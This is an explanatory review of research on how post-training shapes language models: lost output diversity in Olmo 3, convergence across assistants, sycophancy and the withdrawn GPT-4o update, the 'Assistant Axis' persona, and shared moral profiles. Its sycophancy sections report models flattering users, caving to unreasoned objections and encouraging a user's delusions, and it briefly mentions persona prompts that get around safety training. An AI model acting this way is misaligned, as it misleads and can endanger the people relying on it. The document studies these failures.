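In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, three researchers at the University of Sheffield compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They tested the base model and two assistants after each of their three training stages: Instruct, and Think, which reasons at length before it answers. The other six, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

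The researchers tested every version on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions on contested topics. For most tasks they used about 500 prompts and sampled 16 answers to each. They removed Think's written reasoning and scored only its final answers. The table shows the average change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's average embedding distance.

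| Line of training | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The two assistants end up with almost the same amount of variety, but nearly all of Think's loss happens at SFT, while a good part of Instruct's happens at DPO. The researchers attribute this to the training data. Two teacher models wrote Think's example answers, so the answers were probably very similar. Instruct learned from a broader set of sources, which left more variety for DPO to remove.

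The table's comparison of Think and Instruct is imperfect because the Olmo team started Instruct's fine-tuning from the SFT version of Think. Instruct then regained a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost. Its 38% loss is therefore the net result of a large drop and a partial recovery, and the study did not include a model trained on the broader data directly from the base model. Apart from the number of teachers, the two lines also differ in that Instruct's examples leave out the reasoning and add the use of software tools.

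The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The next table breaks down Instruct's losses on five of them, calculated from the study's scores.

| Instruct's task | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| Contested topics | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | −20 | −53 | −1 | 26% |
| Predicting what code does | −9 | −63 | −3 | 26% |
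| School mathematics | −39 | +21 | −37 | 45% |

For stories and contested topics, most of the loss comes at SFT in both assistants. For summaries and reading code, DPO removes more variety than SFT. In school mathematics, DPO restores some variety, but reinforcement learning then removes more than DPO restored. Someone who wants more varied fiction from a model like this would therefore gain most from changing the example answers used in SFT, though DPO looks almost as important on average across tasks.

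RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety on average and at least 71% on every task, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't have to narrow a model much. The type of reward mattered somewhat, with the version trained to follow instructions keeping 99% and one trained to pass software tests keeping 88%. But RL-Zero stayed much closer to the base model in ability. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think, and their stories were no better than the base model's.

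The researchers also tested whether Think's answers are alike because it reasons first. They made it skip the reasoning and concluded that variety did not return on any task, but their scores for summaries don't fit that conclusion. The average distance roughly doubled on all three summary tasks, and for Reddit posts it rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The quality of the news summaries also dropped steeply, so the extra variety may just come from bad summaries. The scores for the other tasks fit the conclusion much better, with only a small rise for stories.

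All the versions ran at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. The shared temperature makes the comparison fair in one sense, but it probably understates how varied the base model is in normal use, and so how much variety is lost in training.

### The same ideas in different words

Across the 15 tasks, the average distance in meaning between answers fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The effective number of distinct answers fell from about 3.4 out of 16 to about 1.8. Measuring only wording would have made the fiction seem far more varied after training, because Think's score for variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

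Part of that rise may not reflect greater variety between stories. The measure pools all 16 answers, so a phrase repeated within one story lowers the score as much as a phrase shared by two stories. Base models tend to get stuck repeating themselves, especially at low temperatures, and an assistant that only stopped doing this would score higher. Repetition within stories does not explain the fall in variety of meaning as easily, since rambling, repetitive stories could still differ from one another in subject.

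Quality and variety conflict most sharply in fiction. The base model's 16 stories on a prompt amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 for both finished assistants. Yet an AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred the assistants' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

These results are compatible because the judge compared one story with another and never saw the other fifteen. The 97% should not be read as a measure of literary merit, because a raw base model is easy to beat, as it may stray from the prompt or never finish, and the researchers describe AI judgments of creative work as supplementary evidence with known limitations.

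On contested topics, the average distance fell by 78% in both assistants, but the contradiction scores fell much less, from 1.09 in the base model to 1.04 in Think and 0.95 in Instruct. Think's answers still contradicted one another on balance, while Instruct's score was just below the neutral point. The large fall in distance could therefore come partly from a shared format and tone, such as a polite opening and a balanced list of considerations, rather than from a loss of different viewpoints.

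The classifier used to measure contradiction works on single sentences, so the researchers paired sentences by position, comparing the first sentence of one answer with the first of another, and so on. Two essays that make the same points in a different order may therefore look unrelated or even opposed. The researchers say they cannot tell whether Think's contradictions reflect several real positions or just inconsistency, nor which viewpoints have disappeared. Answering those questions would require labeling the position each answer takes.

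### Wrong answers and lost alternatives

A model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than right. If a base model answers a sum with 12, 15, 17 and 40, and the assistant gives the correct answer, 12, every time, users lose nothing. The Sheffield team tried to separate this harmless loss from the loss of good alternatives on six tasks where a program can check the answers.

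They measured the average distance between all 16 answers to a prompt, then measured it again using only the correct answers, provided there were at least two. Suppose training lowers the first figure by 0.20 and the second by 0.12. Then 60% of the drop is a narrowing among correct answers, and the other 40% comes from removing mistakes.

The share of the drop in variety that remained among correct answers depended heavily on the task. It was about 83% when the prompt set precise requirements, such as a number of paragraphs, and 57% to 64% for mathematics. In two programming tests it was 38% and less than 10%, so most of the lost variety there had been faulty code. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* concludes that both sides of an old argument are right, since some of the collapse is harmful and some is quality control.

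Losing correct alternatives reduces the benefit of drawing many answers and taking the most common one. On school mathematics, this kind of voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by only 0.4, but Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. A fairer comparison uses two versions that were each right about 49% of the time on a set of algebra problems. The version with twice as much variety among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7. On a test built around common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate, because each model's most common answer tended to be the misconception.

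No program can mark a story as correct, so the researchers could not make the same split for fiction. The base-model stories behind the 63% drop in variety therefore include an unknown number that were incoherent or off the subject. Other work suggests that filtering by quality can reverse the comparison. According to the Sheffield team's summary, a 2025 study by Alexander Shypula and colleagues found that models with preference training had more diversity among their high-quality outputs than models without it.

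For example, suppose a base model writes 16 stories on 16 different ideas, but only three are worth reading, while an assistant writes 16 readable stories on five ideas. The base model is more varied by any of the measures above, but the assistant has given its user five usable ideas instead of three. With a thousand attempts from each and an editor willing to read them all, the base model might well supply more usable ideas, since its rare good stories would keep adding new ones while the assistant's would mostly repeat the same five.

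Peter West and Christopher Potts (2025) reached a result more favourable to base models in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. The claim about randomness is easier to accept, because a good random number is one drawn from an even spread, so quality and variety can't conflict. They can conflict in creative work, where the outcome depends on how strictly the judges filter and how many attempts they allow.

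Embedding measures add another source of error because they may not match what people regard as a different answer. NoveltyBench, a 2025 test of variety, uses a classifier trained on people's judgments of whether two answers were equivalent. Given one pair that people judged different and one they judged equivalent, the classifier ranks the two correctly about 81% of the time. This is a useful advance, but it still makes many mistakes on individual pairs.

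### Do different assistants converge?

Jiang and colleagues tested whether a user who tires of one assistant's ideas would get different ones from another. They took 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each one from each of 25 models. Within a single model, the average similarity of the answers exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the requests. Between two different models, it averaged 0.71 to 0.82.

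Some answers shared whole phrases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both opened an advertisement with "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Qwen returned exactly the same motto for a social media page, which is less surprising because they come from the same developer. Jiang and colleagues also plotted all 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time and described two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

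Schaeffer and colleagues tested this example on 15 more recent models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, again with 50 answers each. They had a language model read all 750 answers and note what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Many other comparisons appeared less often. The shares total more than 100% because some answers contained several metaphors.

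The long tail is weaker evidence of variety than it seems, because it came largely from five models that often listed several metaphors for the user to choose from. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, the river's share rose to 85.1%, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. In a set of Jiang and colleagues' own answers from 43 models, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the answers were, if anything, more uniform than it suggested. The example also favoured the original argument, since time produced some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

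Their objection to the similarity threshold is more serious. Jiang and colleagues noted that randomly paired answers have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, which makes 0.8 look extraordinary, though they describe this range as a guide to the scale and not as a matched baseline. Most random pairs answer different requests, whereas a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief are at least both short sentences about time.

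Schaeffer and colleagues picked out pairs of the original answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them passed the 0.8 threshold, depending on whether a language model or a clustering program had sorted the ideas. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea.

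It doesn't explain the whole effect. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of pairs from the same model had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The true excess might be somewhat larger, because the baseline pairs were also written by models. If assistants share a style when they write about a given subject, that style makes the baseline pairs more similar too and hides some of the convergence.

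Jiang and colleagues also measured convergence between models by taking the 50 most similar of 1,250 answers to each request and counting how many of the 25 models had produced them. If every model had its own distinct style, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 models if the models were interchangeable. The actual average was about eight, which shows some overlap, but nobody knows what number to expect from 25 different human writers.

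The largest gap on both sides of the dispute is the lack of human answers to compare with. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and most writers might well do the same, in which case the models would be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect a small set of human answers to three prompts, but left it out of their results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. A usable comparison would probably need supervised writers, or texts from before chatbots became common.

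Two findings hold up. Individual assistants repeat themselves heavily, and newer ones still do. Schaeffer and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.805 in their own set, in line with the original study. Assistants from different companies also favour the same metaphor for time by a wide margin. Neither finding shows that assistants are less varied than people. Nor does either show that post-training causes the repetition or the agreement, because Jiang and colleagues did not compare the assistants with their base models. The Olmo 3 results include that comparison, but only for one model family, so they can't explain why models from different companies agree.

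Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people rating each answer or pair of answers, and compared them with scores from AI judges and from reward models, which grade answers during training. The scores matched the average human rating less well when the answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed. These mismatches matter because preference training can amplify small differences in score.

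This is a plausible source of sameness, but the test exaggerates the problem. Correlations fall almost automatically when researchers keep only answers of similar quality, because the real differences shrink while the random errors stay the same size. Comparing the size of the gaps in the reward models' scores with the gaps in the human ratings would better show how much false preference the models introduce.

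## Why assistants agree with users and answer directly

Raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, and preference training can turn this into a strong tendency in the model. Unlike a preference for familiar wording, this one favours different answers for different users, depending on what they already think.

### How agreement earns a reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The assistants commented more positively on a poem, argument or mathematical solution when users said they liked it or had written it, and more negatively when users said they disliked it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by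 as much as 27%.

To look for a cause, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each feature raised the chance that people would prefer a response. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best, and truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points.

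Training can greatly amplify a rater preference that is only six points above an even split. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one by 56% to 44%, and the reference model gives the two equal probability. With a penalty β of 0.1, the formula for the best-scoring model makes the agreeing answer about eleven times as likely as the correcting one.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts based on 266 common misconceptions and compared replies that endorsed the misconception with replies that corrected it. A persuasive endorsement scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also usually chose the explained correction, but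 less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The human result is weaker evidence of a preference for agreement than it may seem. The raters were judging someone else's misconception and couldn't look anything up, so some probably believed the wrong answer. The researchers also picked each endorsement from 4,096 attempts, which made it unusually convincing.

### When training amplifies agreement

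A biased reward doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which it does. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the reference model's possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers and m₀ the average over the correcting ones, with each answer weighted by its probability in the reference model. For the best-scoring model,

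odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × m₁/m₀

Agreement therefore increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀, or equivalently, when agreement is positively correlated with exp(r/β) across the reference model's answers. If the penalty is strong, agreement increases when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the others.

With a weak penalty, a few very high scores can reverse the outcome. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers get 0.5 and the tenth, a charming one, gets 2. Agreeing answers then average 0.65. If the reference model agrees 30% of the time, training with a β of 1 lowers that to 26%, but a β of 0.25 raises it to 71%. At the lower β, the exponential gives the charming answers more weight than all the others combined.

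The size of the change also depends on how often the reference model already agrees. If it almost never agrees with a particular false claim, training has little agreement to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the raters' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, agreeing answers earn a higher average reward whenever their average log-odds of winning are positive. Raters can therefore prefer agreement in most comparisons without producing a reward for it. For example, if agreement wins 55% of the time against each of nine corrections but only 5% of the time against an excellent tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative.

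The researchers then measured how common the gap is. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, and the correcting answers scored higher on most of them.

The gap also predicted the effect of selecting answers by reward. The researchers drew several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more answers made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though selecting from finished answers is simpler than training a model.

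In theory, developers could cancel the effect by subtracting a suitable amount from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest such correction but did not test it in training. Applying it would require a program that reliably detects agreement, which is difficult when an answer endorses a view only through its framing.

### Some agreement comes earlier

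Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning had begun, so preference training can't be the only source. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues looked for the origin of sycophancy in 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants. They used multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each answer directly from the model.

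Claims in the prompt already influenced base models. A sentence such as "I think the answer is B" raised the probability of B in all of them. The increase was larger when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger described as usually wrong. Part of the increase came simply from the letter appearing in the prompt, since mentioning that B was one of the options had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

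Models developed the tendency to back down in conversation after pretraining. After each model answered a question, the researchers had the user object without giving a reason or an alternative answer. The three base models they could measure mostly kept their correct answers. The finished assistants abandoned a correct answer more than half the time on the questions they had been least certain about, and Llama 3.1 Instruct did so almost every time.

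This habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In the Tülu 3 family it was strongest at that stage and DPO reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. DPO therefore does not always increase sycophancy, although other researchers found that sycophancy doubled when Olmo 3 went through DPO. Yao and colleagues' main tests covered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used single-letter answers, so a model that reasons at length before replying may behave differently.

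### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model handled memory, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

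OpenAI's usual tests did not catch the problem. The new model scored well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But measuring whether users like a model is a poor way to detect sycophancy, because sycophancy can make them like it more. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch.

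OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT adds to every conversation, and then restored the previous version of the model. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let personality problems block a release, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The episode fits the theory well, since a reward closer to users' immediate approval produced a more agreeable model. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account compares the update with a version that lacked only the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

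### Newer models

Sycophancy remained common in 2026. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models on 390 scenarios designed to elicit sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved some validation. Under ordinary instructions, failure rates on the sycophancy scenarios ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

An instruction to put accuracy first reduced these failures sharply, to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra. It also made the models colder, and their rate of failing to give deserved validation rose from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini and from 0.9% to 15.5% for Astra. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but qualifies this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses.

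Whether models are improving depends on the measure. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), the rate at which models reversed their stance ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral 7B across 17 models, and more capable models did so less often. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every model it tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant trend since 2024. Both results can be true because a model may stop reversing itself under pressure and still present a user's plans favourably.

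These scores also depend on how one defines excessive agreement. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that sycophancy research does not test how people perceive the replies. An AI judge may mark a response as sycophantic when the user sees ordinary politeness, or the reverse.

### Why answers are direct and complete

Training also seems to favour replies that answer the question fully and explicitly. As OpenAI describes it, reinforcement learning scores each response to a prompt, so a response gets credit for what it contains and little or none for improving a later exchange.

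Suppose an assistant is playing a suspect, and the user asks where she was on Tuesday night. The suspect could name the restaurant, change the subject or say nothing. Silence might make the next ten exchanges more interesting, but someone rating that reply alone sees an unanswered question. A clear, polite answer looks more helpful, so the rater would tend to prefer it.

The procedure is documented, but its effect on directness is mostly an inference. The closest measurement comes from Sharma and colleagues, who found that an explained correction did much better against a persuasive endorsement than a bare correction. This suggests a reward for explanation. However, people wrote the bare corrections and a model wrote the explained ones, so the two also differed in style and length. The Olmo team's observation that the longer answer in a pair usually won is similar evidence. A proper test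 would compare equally well-written replies that differ only in whether they answer outright, hint or evade, and would have raters judge them both on their own and as part of a whole conversation.

An assistant can give a full, well-organised reply to every question and still be evasive about whether the user was in the wrong. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) counts indirectness as a form of sycophancy, along with emotional validation and acceptance of the user's framing.

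### The assistant as a learned character

Raters' preferences act on a model that already has a fairly consistent character, the helpful assistant that post-training makes its default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes each token.

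The researchers drew up 275 roles, including consultant, bard and ghost, and wrote five prompts for each. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. An AI judge removed the answers that didn't express the role. The researchers then averaged the model's activations over the remaining answers, separately for full and partial performances, and called the results role vectors. They also averaged the activations over answers the model gave as itself.

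The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

axis = average activation as the default assistant − average of the full role vectors

It closely matches the main dimension along which the roles vary. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lie near the assistant's end of this dimension, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters lie near the opposite end. The order of the roles along it was similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

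The researchers tested whether the axis affects behaviour by adding or subtracting a multiple of it while the model was writing, a technique called steering. They used 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models would normally adopt while still identifying themselves as AI. Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on the role completely. When asked its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own, but after steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role, so moving a model away from the assistant does not necessarily make it better at playing characters.

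Post-training seems to have built the assistant partly from characters the base model already had. When researchers steered base models towards the assistant and had them complete the phrase "My job is to", the models more often named supportive professions such as therapist and consultant. When describing personality, they mentioned friendliness and kindness more often, and the base version of Llama mentioned creativity and curiosity less.

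Models can also drift from the assistant persona during a conversation. In simulated conversations, coding questions kept them close to it, while emotional disclosures and discussions of AI consciousness drew them away. In one case, Qwen called a user with growing delusions "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Sycophancy can therefore also occur outside the default persona, and can become more dangerous as a model moves away from it.

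Lu and colleagues tried to prevent such drift with activation capping. The method measures how far the activations point towards the assistant at several layers of the model, and raises only values below a set threshold, bringing them up to it. With the threshold near the assistant's typical value, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to get around the model's safety training. It also stopped Qwen from encouraging the delusions when the researchers replayed that conversation.

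Capping did not lower scores on four benchmarks, which covered instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers had chosen the best settings using the same kinds of test, so the result probably looks somewhat better than it would on new ones. None of the four measures fiction or role-play, where capping seems most likely to make responses worse. Requests for a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant persona, so capping would tend to pull those responses back toward it. A capped Qwen still agreed to play a broker of inside information, but it refused the user's requests or offered legal alternatives.

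### Agreement without variety

An assistant that agrees with everyone can seem varied when its answers are pooled across users. Suppose one user loves a poem and another hates it, and 95% of the time the assistant gives each the verdict they want. Across both users, half the verdicts are favourable and half unfavourable, so the effective number of verdicts is 2, the highest possible. For each user separately it is only 1.22, and asking again will rarely produce a different opinion.

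Shapira and colleagues explain how training could produce this pattern. Raters may reward agreement whichever side of an issue a prompt takes, so even politically balanced data can teach a model to agree with users. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* tests for this by describing the same dispute to a model from each party's point of view and measuring how often the model sides with both.

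Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, fine-tuned models on one side of disagreements about cultural values. The models increasingly took that side by default and became worse at giving the opposite answer, even when prompted to. This effect differs from sycophancy, in which a model changes sides to suit the user.

The same model can have both problems. Yao and colleagues found that post-training made models much more certain of their first answers: the gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up grew by a factor of about two to twenty. Yet when a user suggested a specific wrong answer, every post-trained version of OLMo 2 switched to it, even on the 20% of questions where the model's correct answer had the largest lead.

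## Why moral answers converge

Assistants from different companies tend to weigh moral considerations similarly. They also give a narrower range of reasons than people do, and they match human opinion best on questions where people agree. Researchers have documented these patterns in finished assistants but know much less about their causes.

### A shared moral profile

Several studies use moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed to explain moral disagreement. The theory sorts moral concerns into six foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. American liberals give most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the foundations more evenly.

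In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,079 everyday dilemmas, each with six possible actions, one for each moral foundation, and tested models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families on them. When the models had to choose among all six actions, they picked Care and Fairness most often and rarely picked Sanctity or Loyalty. The researchers note that these preferences roughly match the morality of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries.

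The profile was less stable when the researchers changed the format. GPT-4o rarely chose the Sanctity action when it had alternatives, but agreed with it comparatively often when it was presented alone. Llama-3-70b often chose the Authority action from a list, but rejected it when it was presented alone. A low rank among six options therefore doesn't mean that a model rejects the value.

GPT-4o also wrote the dilemmas and graded their quality. Jotautaitė and colleagues acknowledge that making all six actions equally compelling is hard. If the Sanctity actions were less attractive, models would choose them less often whatever the models' values.

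A second study avoids this problem by using 116 short scenes that a nationally representative sample of Americans had already rated for a study published in 2015. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six companies to rate the same scenes from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong". In one scene, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

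The models ranked the scenes in roughly the same order as the Americans. But on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The largest gap was on loyalty. Almost every company's larger, more capable models were further from the human ratings than its smaller, older ones.

That trend could mean that better models differ more from ordinary opinion, but it depends on a single human sample from about ten years earlier. The models' profiles also varied, though models from the same company tended to be similar. OpenAI's models gave especially low ratings to disloyalty, while those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the human average.

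An earlier study, first released in December 2024, also found both a common core and real differences among models. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, asked 39 models about five moral trade-offs, such as whether one may withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. Each model answered 161 times, with a different set of permitted answers each time, so it often had to accept a less preferred answer on one question to get its preferred answer on another. Seven models chose consistently enough to pass a test for stable preferences at the 5% level, compared with about two expected by chance.

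Those seven mostly preferred answers near the middle of the scale. Seror then mixed their choices into 500 artificial data sets and measured how often the same preferences could explain the choices of any two models. The figure ranged from 24% to 48% and averaged 30%. He reads this as a shared moral structure with meaningful variation, though without human respondents for comparison it is hard to say whether 30% is high.

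### Where people disagree

An assistant that always gives the majority's verdict will look well aligned on questions where people agree and poorly aligned on divisive ones. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested this with posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers rewrote the posts to disguise their origin and kept 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments by forum users. They asked each of ten models about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the forum's.

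The models' answers came close to the human split when nearly everyone agreed, but the GPT models were off by about 34 percentage points when people divided almost evenly. If 50% of people found an action acceptable, a gap that size would mean the model answered "acceptable" about 84% or 16% of the time. Even the best models often gave the same verdict repeatedly in these cases, usually "acceptable".

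Small samples account for part of the wider gap on divisive questions. Each dilemma had about 32 human judgments, and two random groups of 32 people from an evenly divided population would differ by about 10 points on average. Chance produces a much smaller difference when people nearly all agree. Still, a 34-point gap is far more than chance would explain.

Pooling several models' answers may be fairer than comparing one model with a crowd, since a single person would also give much the same verdict every time. When Russo and colleagues pooled the answers of all ten models, the average gap fell only from about 25 points for the GPT models to 22. Ten independent people would have done much more to reproduce the crowd's disagreement. Assigning the models ages and genders to match the forum's users didn't help either.

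The researchers also used a classifier to identify the values in each explanation and grouped them under 60 headings. People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, but the models used their top ten far more heavily.

| Value | Share of human mentions | Share of model mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 5.5% | 22.3% |
| Compassion | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Respect | 4.2% | 7.8% |
| Care | 3.9% | 12.7% |
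| Well-being | 2.2% | 10.9% |
| Ten most common values of each group | 35.2% | 81.6% |

Some of this concentration may come from the prompt, which told the models to act as impartial moral evaluators and explain themselves concisely, while the forum's users wrote however they liked. The researchers also point out that those users don't represent people in general.

### The same verdict for different reasons

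A model may agree with people's moral judgments but give different reasons for them. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 short moral cases and, for most types of case, choose their reasons from a fixed list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of the cases. The human annotators agreed with one another about 88% of the time, so by this measure the models did about as well as another person would.

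People and models differed more in their reasons. In one case, someone asked whether he should pay cash at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Several models also applied "morally wrong" to the harmless excuse of someone who declined to walk the dog because he had walked it the day before. Across all the cases about excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often, at 38%, while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

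In the cases about excuses, people also named keeping a promise more than any other principle, while the models' answers mentioned it much less and referred more to harm, respect and justice. This could matter in advice about a harmless broken promise to a friend, because an answer that focuses mainly on harm may miss why the friend is upset.

The researchers compared the principles that people and models named when judging everyday wrongdoing. Of all the principles a pair named, the share named by both averaged 0.42 for two people, 0.35 for a person and a model, and 0.69 for two of the leading models. So a model's reasons differed from a person's only slightly more than another person's did, but the leading models' reasons were much more alike than two people's were.

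Only five annotators took part, all from a broadly Central European background. Machidon and colleagues stress that the models' stated reasons may not have produced their verdicts.

### Text, raters or company policy

The simplest explanation for the shared profile is that the models learn from similar text. Jotautaitė and colleagues suspect that models pick up Western norms from their training data, and Seror suggests that the common core may reflect regularities in the data. Since companies train on much of the same data, they could produce similar models without coordinating. This explanation could also fit the finding that more capable models are further from the American public, if people who write online differ from the public and larger models learn those writers' views more accurately.

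Preference training could then exaggerate whatever the text or the raters favour, since it can turn a 60/40 split into near-unanimity. The heavy use of a few values in the Reddit study looks like this kind of exaggeration. But exaggeration alone would not change the order of the values, and people mentioned respect almost twice as often as well-being, while the models mentioned well-being more often. Something else must have favoured well-being and care, such as raters with different priorities from Reddit users, the wording of the prompt or a deliberate choice by developers.

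Developers train for particular values, which could explain why models cluster by company. Kirgis suggests that models may rate disloyalty leniently because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train for directly. He says his study cannot show whether the differences arise in pretraining or post-training. Nor can the other studies described so far, because they compare finished models that differ in training text, raters and policy all at once.

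Separating these causes requires comparing a model before and after a known stage of training. *Value Drifts* (2025) did this with models including a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, recording their stances on topics such as abortion. SFT largely set those stances. Preference training on two popular public data sets then changed them very little with any of three algorithms, including DPO. This fits the Olmo 3 results, in which most of the loss of variety on contested topics also happened during SFT.

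These results count against preference training as the main cause, at least with those data sets. Perhaps the two answers in a training pair rarely take opposite moral stances, so the model learns little about which stance to favour. A company that wrote its pairs to promote particular values might get a different result.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) provides further evidence that post-training matters. It compares the Instruct and Think versions of Olmo 3 and finds that the type of post-training could affect how a model balanced what it judged to be right against what it predicted people would do, though not in every setting.

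### Training a model to take one side

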